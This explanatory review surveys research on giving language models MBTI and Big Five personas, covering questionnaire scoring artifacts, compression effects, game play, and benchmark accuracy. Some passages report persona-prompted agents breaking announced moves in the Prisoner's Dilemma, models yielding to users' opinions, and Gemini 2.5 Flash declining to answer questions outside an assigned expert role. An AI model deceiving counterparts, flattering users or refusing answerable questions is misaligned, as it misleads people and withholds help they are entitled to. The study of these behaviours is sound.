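A model can give the right rating by matching a test statement to a sentence in its type description that means the same thing. In *When Personality Meets Quantization*, which follows La Cava and Tagarelli's method, the ISTJ description includes "organized" and "systematic", and one test statement is "You like to use organizing tools like schedules and lists." The ENFJ description portrays someone highly attuned to other people's emotions, and another statement is "You know at first glance how someone is feeling."

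The prompts in MBTI-in-Thoughts also contain the four worked examples. One example in the printed sample is a rejection of large, spontaneous gatherings, with the explanation "As an introverted personality, I prefer quiet, planned settings". The model then has to rate a statement about finding it daunting to network with strangers. It has just seen the letter, the reason for the answer and the form the answer should take.

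That sample also contradicts itself. Its heading calls it an INFJ example, but its text assigns INTJ, and one of the worked answers begins "As a feeling personality". This may be only a misprint, but it illustrates the problem. A model that ignored the assigned type and copied the examples would come out as an INFJ, and a researcher looking for an INFJ would count that as a success.

Wang and colleagues' more elaborate method has the same weakness. It replaces the label with a description based on Jung's functions, and all three models then got every letter of every type right on both questionnaires. But the sample prompt for an INTP includes the advice "when asked about plans or preferences, express curiosity and flexibility rather than finality", followed by a question about whether the model would plan a day out or just go. Advice like this could account for much of the improvement over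 the bare label, which was largest on the sensing–intuition and judging–perceiving scales.

A pass shows that the model understood the label or description and could apply it to dozens of separate statements, which Bloom and Baichuan could not do. It shows a little more when the prompt doesn't contain a statement in any form. If a model told only that it is an INTP says it would rather work alone, it has added something about INTPs that the prompt didn't include. But these answers are all self-report, so researchers have to give the model another kind of task to find out whether the persona affects anything else, as Besta and colleagues did with stories and games.

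### What type is a model with no assigned type?

Researchers have also given models the test without assigning a type. La Cava and Tagarelli found that, at a temperature close to zero, most of their 12 models tested as ENFJ. The exceptions included Mixtral (INFJ), Mistral (ESFJ) and Vicuna (ENTJ). All 12 tested as judging types. La Cava and Tagarelli connect ENFJ with the role of a teacher and suggest that this type suits the purpose of language models.

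This explanation is plausible because developers train chatbots to be warm, helpful, well organised and interested in the user's problem, and a person with those qualities could easily test as an ENFJ. *When Personality Meets Quantization* similarly suggests that the result comes from the "AI assistant" character that models acquire in later training.

There is a duller explanation, though. Of the 60 statements printed in that paper, 49 concern the four MBTI letters, and 11 concern the website's fifth scale. Sorted by their wording, the 49 are slightly unbalanced:

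| Letter pair | Statements where agreement favours the first letter | Statements where agreement favours the second |
|---|---|---|
| E or I | 7 | 5 |
| N or S | 7 | 5 |
| F or T | 8 | 5 |
| J or P | 7 | 5 |

The paper scores each answer from +3 for "Agree" to −3 for "Disagree", reverses the sign where agreement favours the second letter, and adds up the results. A model that answered "Agree" to everything would score (7 − 5) × 3 = +6 for extraversion, intuition and judging, and (8 − 5) × 3 = +9 for feeling. It would be typed as an ENFJ, and so would a model that partially agreed with everything, even though some of the statements contradict each other.

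People also tend to agree with statements whatever their content, so psychologists usually balance statements where agreeing indicates a trait with statements where agreeing indicates its opposite. Chatbots may share this habit because their training rewards agreeable answers. In this paper, "Agree" was also option A, so a model that tended to pick the first option would appear to agree too.

Agreement alone can't explain these results. A model that agreed equally with every statement would not come out as an ESFJ, as Mistral did, or an ENTJ, as Vicuna did, so those two must have rated some statements differently from others. But the margins are small, so even a mild tendency to agree could decide a close letter. La Cava and Tagarelli asked the questions separately and in random order, which stops earlier answers from influencing later ones but doesn't correct for a tendency to agree. A better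 test would balance the statements and repeat each one with its meaning reversed and the options in a different order.

Tests with two options avoid the problem of agreement and produce a wider range of types. Pan and Zeng classified ChatGPT as an ENTJ, GPT-4 as an INTJ and four open models as ISTJ, ENFP, INFP and INFJ. According to Wang and colleagues, another study from the same year classified ChatGPT as an ENFJ. The two studies used different questions, and the model may also have changed between them.

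Some of these types are barely distinguishable from chance. Bloom, the supposed ISTJ, split its answers 13 to 8 for introversion, 14 to 12 for sensing, 13 to 11 for thinking and 12 to 10 for judging. Coin tosses would often produce splits like these. The standard deviation for 26 tosses is √26 / 2, or about 2.5, and 14 is only one more than the expected 13. Even the introversion score, the furthest from an even split, is only about 1.1 standard deviations away.

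This also weakens another of Pan and Zeng's findings. When they trained Bloom further on Chinese Wikipedia, on questions and answers, or on exam problems, its type changed to INTP, INFP or ISTP, but no score moved by more than two answers. They acknowledge that the MBTI is not a rigorous test and recommend it only as a rough indicator for models.

Temperature also affects some models' results. When La Cava and Tagarelli raised it from 0.01 to 0.7, the number of types the open model Falcon tested as rose from two to 12, while several others, including the Llama models, still tested as ENFJ. Chance plays almost no part at the lower setting, so 30 identical results there are not 30 independent confirmations of a model's type.

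### How compression changes the result

*When Personality Meets Quantization*, published in August 2026, tests whether a model keeps its type after it is compressed by quantization, which stores the model's parameters less precisely, typically in 4 bits each instead of 16. Quantized models need much less memory, and many people use them. The researchers tested six models in their original versions, two kinds of 4-bit version (GPTQ and AWQ) and an extreme 2-bit version. They always took the most probable of the seven options to remove chance from the sampling.

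Compression made little difference to the type of an unprompted model. Of the 24 versions, 19 scored as ENFJ and five as ENTJ. Five of the 18 compressed versions differed in type from the original, each only in the thinking–feeling letter.

The prompt had more effect when it assigned a type and described that type. For three of the models, the figures below show how many of the 16 assigned types each one matched exactly.

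| Model | Original | 4-bit (GPTQ) | 4-bit (AWQ) | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Moderate compression had little effect on the two smaller models, but extreme compression made them worse at following the prompt. The 2-bit Mistral tested as an ENFJ regardless of the prompt.

The original Llama 3.1 70B tested as an ENFJ under all 16 descriptions, but its compressed versions tested as the described type for most of them. The paper also reports that the original Qwen2.5 72B always tested as an ENFJ. It interprets this as robustness, meaning that large models keep their own personality and compression makes them less able to do so.

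That reading is hard to accept without further evidence. Compressing a model discards information about its parameters, which should not normally make it much better at following instructions, yet even the 2-bit version of the 70B model matched 12 types. A fault in how the researchers ran the two large uncompressed models would produce the same pattern, particularly if it made the models choose option A every time, which also gives ENFJ. The individual ratings could show whether a model had a firm personality or gave answers that didn't depend on the questions, which the final types alone can't show.

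The original Llama 3.1 8B got 10 of 64 letters wrong, each time giving a letter from ENFJ instead. It turned sensing into intuition six times, introversion into extraversion twice and perceiving into judging twice. The prompt seems to have moved the model away from its default type, but not always far enough. Some of the errors match those in Wang and colleagues' study. The 4-bit versions of the 70B model turned ISFP into INFP and ENTJ into ESTJ, although in this case the prompt included a full description of the type.

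The researchers also looked at how an answer forms inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, and it is possible to calculate which option the model would favour if it stopped at any one of them. They measured its uncertainty at each layer with entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each of the seven options. H is zero if the model is certain and log 7, or about 1.95, if all seven options are equally likely. Uncertainty stayed high until about layer 21 and then fell sharply. Telling the model that it was an ENFJ made its final answers more decisive, and telling it that it was an ISTP, the exact opposite, made them less so. This fits the idea of a default character that some labels reinforce and others oppose, although the model may also simply have a clearer idea of what an ENFJ would say.

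The last experiment mixed the final layer's preferences with those of an earlier layer. The unprompted model then drifted through several types, while the model told to be an ENFJ stayed an ENFJ. But the earlier layer was weighted 5 to 40 times as heavily as the final one, so the results mostly show what the model would have answered if it had stopped at the earlier layer. They aren't evidence that a model's measured type tends to drift in ordinary use.

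### Can any personality test of a model be reliable?

The best case for such tests comes from the Big Five. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, found that some models' Big Five scores were reliable and valid under particular prompting conditions. The evidence was stronger for larger and instruction-tuned models. So some questionnaire results are more than noise, and Bloom's near-even splits in 2023 are weak evidence about a model that gives consistent answers to many differently worded questions about the same trait.

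The Big Five has the same practical advantage with models as with people, because a small change in a score never produces a new type. La Cava and Tagarelli gave the same 12 models a 44-item Big Five test, and the scores of nine mostly moved in the direction of the prompt, including some models that rarely matched an assigned MBTI type. Vicuna, which tested as ENFJ under every MBTI prompt at the lower temperature, scored 50% higher on openness when told to be open.

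In the unprompted results, the models tended to score high on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, which is how a person might answer to make a good impression at a job interview. A model could give those answers every time, under any wording, because it was trained to present itself that way. The score would then reliably measure how the model describes itself, but finding out whether it also works conscientiously would take a different kind of test.

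## Does a type label change what the model writes and decides?

Giving a model a personality type can change the stories it writes and the choices it makes, sometimes by a lot. But the changes tend to follow the popular image of the personality, and in some tasks the models' behavior shifted in the opposite direction from that of real people. In other tasks, a model that described itself as more agreeable or more self-controlled behaved much as it had before. Most experiments on decisions use Big Five descriptions, so there is less evidence about MBTI types and very little about type labels given without a description.

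### Feeling types write more emotional stories

Besta and colleagues randomly picked 100 story ideas from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories based on ideas that others post. For each idea, Qwen3-235B wrote one story as each of the 16 types, one as an expert with no particular personality, and one with no persona, for a total of 1,800 stories. Another model scored them, and the most upvoted human story for each idea served as a comparison.

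Stories by the eight Feeling types were more emotional and personal than those by Thinking types, and had happier endings. The difference was clearest for INFP, INFJ and ISFP. Feeling types also scored higher on these qualities than the expert and the baseline, so the persona changed the model's usual style.

The effect on quality was smaller. Stories written with a type generally held together better and repeated themselves less than the human ones, but so did the expert and baseline stories, which were written without a type. Readability was an exception, with most types scoring higher than the human writers, the expert and the baseline. A model did the scoring, so human readers might disagree.

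The prompt strongly emphasized the type. Before writing the story, the model had to explain how the task related to its personality, starting with "I am a(n)" and the name of its type. It then had to reason about the story with explicit references to its traits, which the prompt described as "absolutely necessary". A model assigned INFP had therefore already written a passage about being an INFP when it began the story, and it continued from that text. Only adding "Answer as an INFP" to an ordinary request may have a weaker effect.

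### Thinking types defect more often

In the second experiment, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o played two-player games, mainly the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The agents also played Hawk-Dove, in which an aggressive player beats a peaceful one but two aggressive players both score zero.

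In each round, the agents exchanged one message and then chose an action. They did not know each other's type, and the researchers told them that their actions did not have to match their messages. The prompts also led each agent to believe that it was playing against a human.

Models prompted with Thinking types defected in about 90% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and those prompted with Feeling types defected in about 50%. Besta and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant. It also fits the MBTI definitions of Thinking and Feeling.

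However, the paper gives no figures for agents without a persona in these games, so it's unclear which letter caused the difference. The instructions told every player to compete for the most points and not to aim for fairness or cooperation. GPT-4o might defect in most rounds under those instructions even without a persona, in which case only the Feeling types changed its behavior. The printed game prompt also has only a placeholder for the persona, so the effect could come from a label, a long description or both. The researchers also say they "omit data that does not yield relevant insights", so the published effects are probably among the larger ones.

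Besta and colleagues also measured how often agents changed their action within a game. The rate was about 0.07 for Thinking types and 0.16 for Feeling types, which they interpret as a trade-off between steady planning and flexibility. But an agent that nearly always defects will rarely switch. If agents chose at random in each round, one that defected 90% of the time would switch between rounds 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and one that defected half the time would switch 50% of the time. The reported rate for Thinking types is 39% of the first figure, and the rate for Feeling types is 32% of the second. By this rough comparison, Feeling types were no more changeable than their defection rate would suggest, so the switching result may add little to the defection result.

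Honesty depended more on the first letter of the type. Introverts did what they had announced about 54% of the time, and extraverts about 33%. Judging types were also more honest than perceiving types, but the difference was smaller. Only the gap between introverts and extraverts was steady across the other games the researchers tried.

Besta and colleagues explain this gap by describing introverts as cautious and extraverts as inclined to take social risks and manage impressions. They offer no data on whether introverted people keep their word more often in such games, so the result matches a stereotype at best. In one of their games, players score only if they choose the same option, so a false announcement helps nobody. If extraverts also kept their word less often in that game, strategic lying can't fully explain the gap. Honesty is also hard to score when messages are vague. One player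 in the printed example writes that it must put its own outcomes first and will see how the round unfolds, which may or may not count as announcing a defection.

The researchers add that models prompted as introverts wrote longer explanations and took longer to respond, which they see as a sign of deeper reflection. But a longer explanation takes a model more time to write whether or not the reasoning is better.

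### What the agents would earn

The defection rates can be turned into points. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that both agents choose independently in every round. If p is an agent's chance of cooperating and q is its opponent's, the agent's average score per round is

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + 0 × p(1 − q) + 1 × (1 − p)(1 − q)

A Thinking agent cooperates 10% of the time and a Feeling agent 50%. Against the Feeling agent, the Thinking agent scores an average of 0.15 + 2.25 + 0 + 0.45 = 2.85 points. The same calculation for each pairing gives the following scores.

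| Agent | Points against a Thinking agent | Points against a Feeling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1.29 | 2.85 |
| Feeling | 0.85 | 2.25 |

The Thinking agent does better against either opponent, but two Feeling agents earn 2.25 points each while two Thinking agents earn only 1.29 each. A company would therefore prefer the Thinking persona for winning a single bargain and the Feeling persona for getting its own agents to work together. Besta and colleagues give similar advice. But the advantage comes entirely from how often the agents defect, so any other instruction with the same effect on that rate would earn the same points.

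Real opponents also react to the agent's moves. Suppose the opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. Over ten rounds, an agent that always defects earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, and one that always cooperates earns 30. The Thinking agent's usual choice to defect is therefore a poor one against such an opponent, even if the only goal is to maximize its own score.

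### Simulated customers with MBTI letters

A persona can also simulate a user. Cheng, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Exploring Personality-Aware Interactions in Salesperson Dialogue Agents*, tested a sales chatbot on simulated customers to see whether the customers' personalities affected its success. The chatbot starts with small talk and tries to steer the conversation towards a sale. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, generated the customers' side of the conversation.

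ChatGPT wrote ten short biographies for each of the eight MBTI letters, working from a list of that letter's supposed characteristics. One extravert is Mia Gomez, a 27-year-old event planner who loves meeting new people and dancing at local clubs. Her biography does not mention the MBTI, so the customer model was following a description rather than a label. Each of the 80 customers had five conversations with the chatbot, which made 50 conversations for each letter.

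The paper's introduction states that extraverts had the highest success rate, at 82.7%, and judging types the lowest, at 62.1%. These figures are GPT-4's ratings of how natural the conversations sounded, not success rates. The comparison is also wrong because extraversion and judging are not opposites. The success rates reported later in the paper are much closer together.

| Letter pair | Success with the first letter | Success with the second letter |
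|---|---|---|
| E or I | 42.0% | 40.4% |
| S or N | 44% | 50% |
| T or F | 38% | 36% |
| J or P | 40% | 46% |

The largest gap is six percentage points, or three conversations out of 50. If every customer had the same 42% chance of a successful conversation, the difference between two groups of 50 would have a standard deviation of about ten points. None of these gaps is good evidence that personality affected sales.

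Cheng and colleagues found a clearer difference in how often the chatbot decided to stay on the same topic. It did so 40% of the time with Perceiving customers and 31% with Judging ones (p = 0.013, so a gap this large would appear by chance about 1.3% of the time). But they compared four letter pairs on three outcomes, and 12 independent comparisons with no real effects would have about a 15% chance of producing at least one result that strong. They also suggest that Feeling customers' greater engagement contributed to higher success rates, but their figures show slightly fewer successes with Feeling customers than with Thinking ones.

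Naturalness ratings were 62% for judging customers and 74% for perceiving customers, but the biographies may also differ in other ways. Every customer is either an introvert or an extravert, and either a judging or a perceiving type, so the average over each pair should be about the same if the groups are otherwise comparable. The average was about 82% for introverts and extraverts, but 68% for judging and perceiving customers. That gap of about 14 points is larger than the 12-point gap between judging and perceiving customers, and neither letter pair can explain it.

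The personas did change the conversations. In the printed examples, a sensing customer asks where to go for dinner and quickly gets to the point, while an intuitive one talks at length about stargazing and our tiny place in the universe. A company could use these simulated customers to test a chatbot on different styles of conversation, but it would need data from real introverts to predict how they would respond to the chatbot.

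### A new self-description, the same behaviour

If a persona affects a model the way personality affects a person, a change in the model's self-report should come with a matching change in its behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Personality Illusion* with 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3-235B and several versions of Llama. They wrote one agreeable persona and one that was good at self-regulation (controlling impulses and working towards goals), each in three styles of prompt.

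The agreeable persona should make a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to yield to the user's opinion. To measure this, the researchers asked the model about a moral dilemma, asked again after stating a user's opposing view, and recorded whether it changed its answer. The self-regulated persona should make a model more cautious. They measured this with a card game in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing points for bad ones.

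The agreeable and self-regulated personas both strongly changed the models' questionnaire answers but had little effect on what the models did. The researchers measured this by predicting from the results whether the prompt had included a persona. In a typical result for the agreeable persona, each extra standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt had included it by about 52, while each extra standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03. One prompt style had a statistically significant but modest effect on sycophancy, with an odds ratio of about 1.4. The self-regulated persona had no significant effect on the card game in any prompt style.

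Han and colleagues also asked whether models' self-reports, given without a persona, predicted their behaviour. Across five tasks, the links between traits and behaviour matched the direction found in human studies about as often as expected by chance. Only Qwen3-235B did clearly better than chance, at 82%, although GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored above 60%.

This second result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers analysed each model separately. The differences in a model's self-reports came from chance, temperature and small changes to the system prompt, whereas studies of people compare individuals who really differ. A questionnaire could describe a model's usual behaviour well and still fail to predict such small differences. The persona experiment doesn't have this problem because the self-reports changed a great deal. Its main limitation is that it covers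 only two traits, with one task each, and no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### When the reasons change but the choice does not

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) found a similar split within a single game, the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Here the proposer had €40 and could offer either €20 or €8.

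The researchers gave 17 fairly small open models personas with one of five levels of selfishness. At the lowest level, the prompt included "You prioritize fairness and cooperation over personal gain". At the highest, it included "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests, often at the expense of others". As proposers, the models made fair offers 91% of the time at the lowest level and 17% at the highest. In the human study the researchers used for comparison, selfish people also made fewer fair offers, but the decline was less steep.

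As responders, the models accepted the €8 about 80% of the time, no matter how selfish their persona was meant to be. But their written reasons changed with the persona, especially in how they discussed fairness. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models adopted the persona's language without a corresponding change in motivation.

Another explanation is that a selfish character would accept €8 because it is better than nothing, while a kind one might accept because rejecting the offer would cost the other player €32. Both would make the same choice for different reasons, as the models did. The comparison with people doesn't settle the matter, because Ferraz and colleagues say in one place that selfish people accept unfair offers more often and in another that they reject them more often. It shows only that people's responses varied with selfishness and the models' responses hardly did.

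The proposers' results are also less impressive than they look. If a prompt asks for fairness over personal gain, and the model must then choose between a fair split and a profitable one, the instruction nearly determines the choice. The same problem affects questionnaires that repeat the persona's wording.

*Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents* reports a less direct test, in which the persona did affect behaviour. Newsham and Prince (2025) gave agents 500 to-do lists for a working day and asked them to choose tasks one at a time until they had finished everything. The persona was a single sentence that did not mention any of the tasks, such as "Imagine you are an extraverted person, characterised by being outgoing, energetic, public".

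With GPT-4o, conscientious agents scheduled email, planning and meetings earlier, while agents with the opposite persona started with personal time, reading and social media. Extraverts preferred calls and teamwork, and introverts preferred reading and quiet reflection. The agents had to complete every task, so the persona changed only the order.

Without a persona, GPT-4o kept the original order for about the first half of the list. Every persona made it depart from that order earlier, even those with no obvious connection to office work, so some of the change may come from having a persona at all. The differences between opposite personas are better evidence that the specific trait matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, rearranged the lists even without a persona, and the traits made little further difference. Newsham and Prince judged the results by what psychologists would expect of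 each trait and did not give the same lists to people.

### People or stereotypes?

A model could follow a persona consistently and still be wrong about how such people behave. *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human results in two experiments. One was the Ultimatum Game, with the model as the responder. The other was the psychologist Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The teacher doesn't know the shocks are fake.

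The researchers described each trait with a list of adjectives and set its strength with words such as "a bit" or "extremely". All the models gave answers that fit the persona on a 300-item personality questionnaire, but their decisions matched the findings in humans in only one of four cases.

| Trait increased in the prompt | Decision | People with more of the trait | Models with more of the trait |
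|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Accept an unfair offer | More likely | More likely |
| Openness | Accept an unfair offer | More likely | Less likely |
| Agreeableness | Keep giving shocks | More willing | Less willing |
| Conscientiousness | Keep giving shocks | More willing | No significant change |

The Ultimatum Game results cover seven models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More openness made all seven more likely to reject an offer. Even when the effect was in the right direction, a stronger adjective did not always make it larger.

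Only GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 followed the Milgram procedure well enough to include. On average, GPT-4o stopped at step 29 without a persona, step 34 as the least agreeable teacher, and between steps 5 and 6 as the most agreeable one. The other two models' stopping points shifted in the same directions, but by less.

Agreeable people may obey the experimenter because they are cooperative and dislike conflict. In everyday English, though, "agreeable" means nice, which suggests someone who wouldn't give a stranger electric shocks. Zakazov and colleagues similarly conclude that the trait worked as a measure of how "good" or "evil" the teacher was. Some of the most agreeable teachers apologised to the learner and showed remorse.

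The human evidence is limited too, because the findings about unfair offers come from one doctoral dissertation and those about shocks from one study. Either could be wrong. The settings also differed, since Milgram's participants believed they were hurting someone, while the models were continuing a story about a character called "The Teacher". Still, a model can pass a personality questionnaire and then behave in a way we would not expect from the human evidence.

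In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the effect of agreeableness is closer to its effect in people. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) measured the Big Five scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, then had each model play ten-round games against five fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and one that always defects. Some prompts included the model's own scores, and others included the same scores with one trait changed to the minimum or maximum.

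Agreeableness had by far the largest effect on cooperation in all three models, and the other four traits had little effect. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes a study by Kagel and McGee (2014) in which agreeableness also predicted cooperation among people in a repeated version of the game. Feeling types tend to be more agreeable than Thinking types, so it is at least plausible that they would play more cooperatively, as they did in MBTI-in-Thoughts. But the correlation between Feeling and agreeableness in people is moderate, and a gap of 40 percentage points is much larger than we would expect from that.

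The same paper also cites Lönnqvist and colleagues (2011), who found that personality predicted people's choices only when they played for real rewards, and that the traits that mattered were low neuroticism and high openness. Models never play for real money, so their games are more like the hypothetical version, in which personality did not predict people's choices. When a persona has a strong effect in these games, the model is probably acting out what an agreeable character is supposed to do.

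Another of Sakai and colleagues' results supports this. All three models cooperated more when the prompt included their own measured personality scores. If those scores described a disposition that already controlled the models' play, adding them to the prompt should have made little difference. More likely, a high number next to "Agreeableness" acted as a hint about how to play.

This may also explain why personas affect some tasks much more than others. "Agreeable" is easy to connect with cooperating, and "conscientious" with answering email, but "self-regulated" doesn't suggest any particular number of cards. Researchers could test the idea by removing suggestive words from a game. Besta and colleagues list a game with nearly the same payoffs as the Prisoner's Dilemma whose options are called just A and B, but for their additional games they report honesty, not how often each type chose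 the selfish option.

### Different models, different effects

The more cooperative personas also made some models easier to exploit, especially the older models in Sakai and colleagues' study. When told its personality scores, GPT-3.5 Turbo cooperated more, mainly with opponents that always defected or chose at random. Cooperating with such opponents does not earn better treatment later. GPT-5 was more selective and remained cautious with uncooperative opponents.

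*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) reports the same weakness in an experiment that changed a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. Steering the model towards agreeableness made it more forgiving and much less likely to retaliate, but increased exploitation more than any other trait did. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B cooperated in a median of 70% of rounds and Gemma 2 9B in 10%. That gap is larger than the one between Thinking and Feeling types, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of persona.

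The rest of the prompt matters as well. When Besta and colleagues told GPT-4o to compete for the most points, it defected in about 90% of rounds as a Thinking type. But Sakai and colleagues, who also tested GPT-4o, say their models never became clearly exploitative, perhaps because safety training discourages it (quoted in Hedrih, 2026, *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*).

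Two versions of one model can respond differently to the same persona. Zakazov and colleagues found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was less prone to give shocks than the May 2024 version and much more sensitive to the most agreeable persona. GPT-5 is the newest model in these experiments, apart from GPT-5.1 in a small replication by Ferraz and colleagues. Sakai and colleagues ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. The strongest models of late 2026 might follow a persona more closely in their decisions, or might detect more often when its stereotype is a bad guide to the task.

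## Does a type label change how often the model is right?

A type label alone has not been shown to make a model more accurate, and a short prompt about Thinking or Feeling can make a small model slightly less accurate. Accuracy only applies to tasks with a correct answer, such as computing 17 × 24, answering a science question, or writing a program that must pass a set of tests. A model prompted as an INFP can write a more emotional story than one prompted as an ENTJ, but that doesn't make the story better.

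A persona could make a model more accurate by leading it to imitate more accurate writing. Physicists' writing contains more correct physics than the general public's, so a model that imitates a physicist might make fewer mistakes. A persona could also make the model less accurate, if it plays a character who wouldn't know the answer or if the extra instruction distracts it from the question. Or it could have no effect, because the right answer depends only on the question. MBTI theory gives little reason to expect an effect, since the letters don't measure skill.

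### Thinking and Feeling prompts on standard tests

Besta and colleagues report that standard benchmarks of factual recall and reasoning, such as BIG-Bench, showed "minimal behavioral variation" between personalities. They suspect that these fixed sets of test questions leave too little room for interpretation, so they chose stories and games instead, where personality was more likely to matter.

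Choosing tasks where types were likely to make a difference is a sensible way to study what a personality changes, but it limits the researchers' claim that personality types make agents more effective. A difference in style or strategy isn't always an improvement. An agent that defects more often is more effective only if defecting suits its user. Where "effective" means getting the answer right, their own observation suggests that the type hardly matters.

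*More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on three tests of this kind: ARC-Easy (multiple-choice school science questions), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and GSM8K (maths word problems). Its benchmark, SPACE, mainly compares prompting with training, but also tests whether either affects basic abilities. The Thinking prompt tells the model to decide "using objective logic and consistency", and the Feeling prompt "using empathy and personal values". Both name the MBTI preference and tell the model to apply it silently and follow the required format. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

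| Model and prompt | ARC-Easy | BoolQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Thinking | −3.70 | −0.80 | −1.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Feeling | −5.65 | +0.20 | −1.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Thinking | −1.95 | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Feeling | −2.00 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Thinking | −0.85 | −4.05 | −0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Feeling | −1.35 | −3.85 | −0.23 |

Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell in all six cases, and five of the falls were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The largest fall was Llama's, from 82.25% to 76.60%, or 113 more wrong answers out of 2,000. On BoolQ, only the two falls for Qwen2.5 7B were significant. No change on GSM8K was significant.

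Whether the prompt specifies Thinking or Feeling seems to matter less than whether there is a prompt at all. Both prompts lowered the science scores, which suggests that "objective logic" in the Thinking prompt did not improve the models' reasoning. The Feeling prompt scored lower than the Thinking prompt on ARC-Easy in each model, but never by more than two points.

Liu and colleagues also trained the two preferences into four models. Without a prompt, these versions scored almost the same as the originals. Of 24 changes, 22 were smaller than 1.2 points, and only one, a fall of 2.25 points on BoolQ, was significant in the main analysis. This suggests that the added prompt text lowers scores more than the preference itself does. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the training also shifted the models' questionnaire answers less than the prompts did.

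Some of the lost accuracy may be due to formatting. On ARC-Easy and BoolQ, the researchers counted an answer as wrong if their program couldn't read it, even if the answer was correct.

The scoring rule can greatly affect GSM8K results. Without a persona, Qwen2.5 7B scored less than 16%, while the smaller Llama model scored 79%. But Llama's answer was marked correct if any number in the response matched, while only the last number counted in Qwen's prompted runs. A version of Llama trained towards Feeling scored 78% under the lenient rule and 13% in a later comparison that used the strict one. In that comparison, adding a Thinking prompt raised its score to 56%, and a Feeling prompt raised it to 53%. Both prompts contain a reminder about format, which is a likelier explanation for the gains than opposite personalities both improving the model's arithmetic so much.

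### Do other personas make models more accurate?

Researchers have tested other personas far more thoroughly than personality types. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tried 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother or boss, on open models from four families. The models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering subjects from law to physics.

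No role gave significantly better accuracy than having no role. Most made no difference, and some lowered accuracy. A role from the right field, such as a lawyer for a law question, beat one from the wrong field by only about 0.4 percentage points.

The results look much better if one picks the best role for each question after seeing which answers were right. That might suggest that every question has an ideal persona, but with 162 attempts luck could produce the same result. Suppose that small changes in wording give a model a 5% chance of getting a hard question right. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 162 roles succeeds is

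1 − 0.95¹⁶² ≈ 99.98%

With 16 personality types, the chance that at least one appears to have an effect at the 5% significance level by luck alone is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, if the tests are independent. A useful method has to choose the role before anyone knows the answer. Zheng and colleagues tried several methods, including classifiers trained on some of the questions. Most did only slightly better than choosing at random, and for Qwen they did worse.

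In the Wharton School report *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested the advice to tell a model that it is an expert, which Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all given in some form. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

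No expert persona reliably improved any model's GPQA scores, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better with all five expert personas, gaining 8.9 points with the engineer. The other five models showed no significant gains. The baseline prompt already told the models that they were "a very intelligent assistant", so adding an expert persona may have had less effect.

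Personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese, often lowered accuracy. Yet a "young child" who sometimes mixes things up raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's GPQA score by 9.8 points. Basil and colleagues treat this as a quirk of that model, which seems right, since a few odd results are to be expected across so many combinations of model and persona. Gemini 2.5 Flash also took some expert roles too literally. When assigned the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of about 10.6 of the 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

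However, some personas change accuracy a great deal. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) also used 162 personas, but theirs included religions, political ideologies, nationalities and levels of education. They tested seven models and compared the personas with 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant". These paraphrases are a better control than a blank prompt because they show how much scores vary when only the wording changes.

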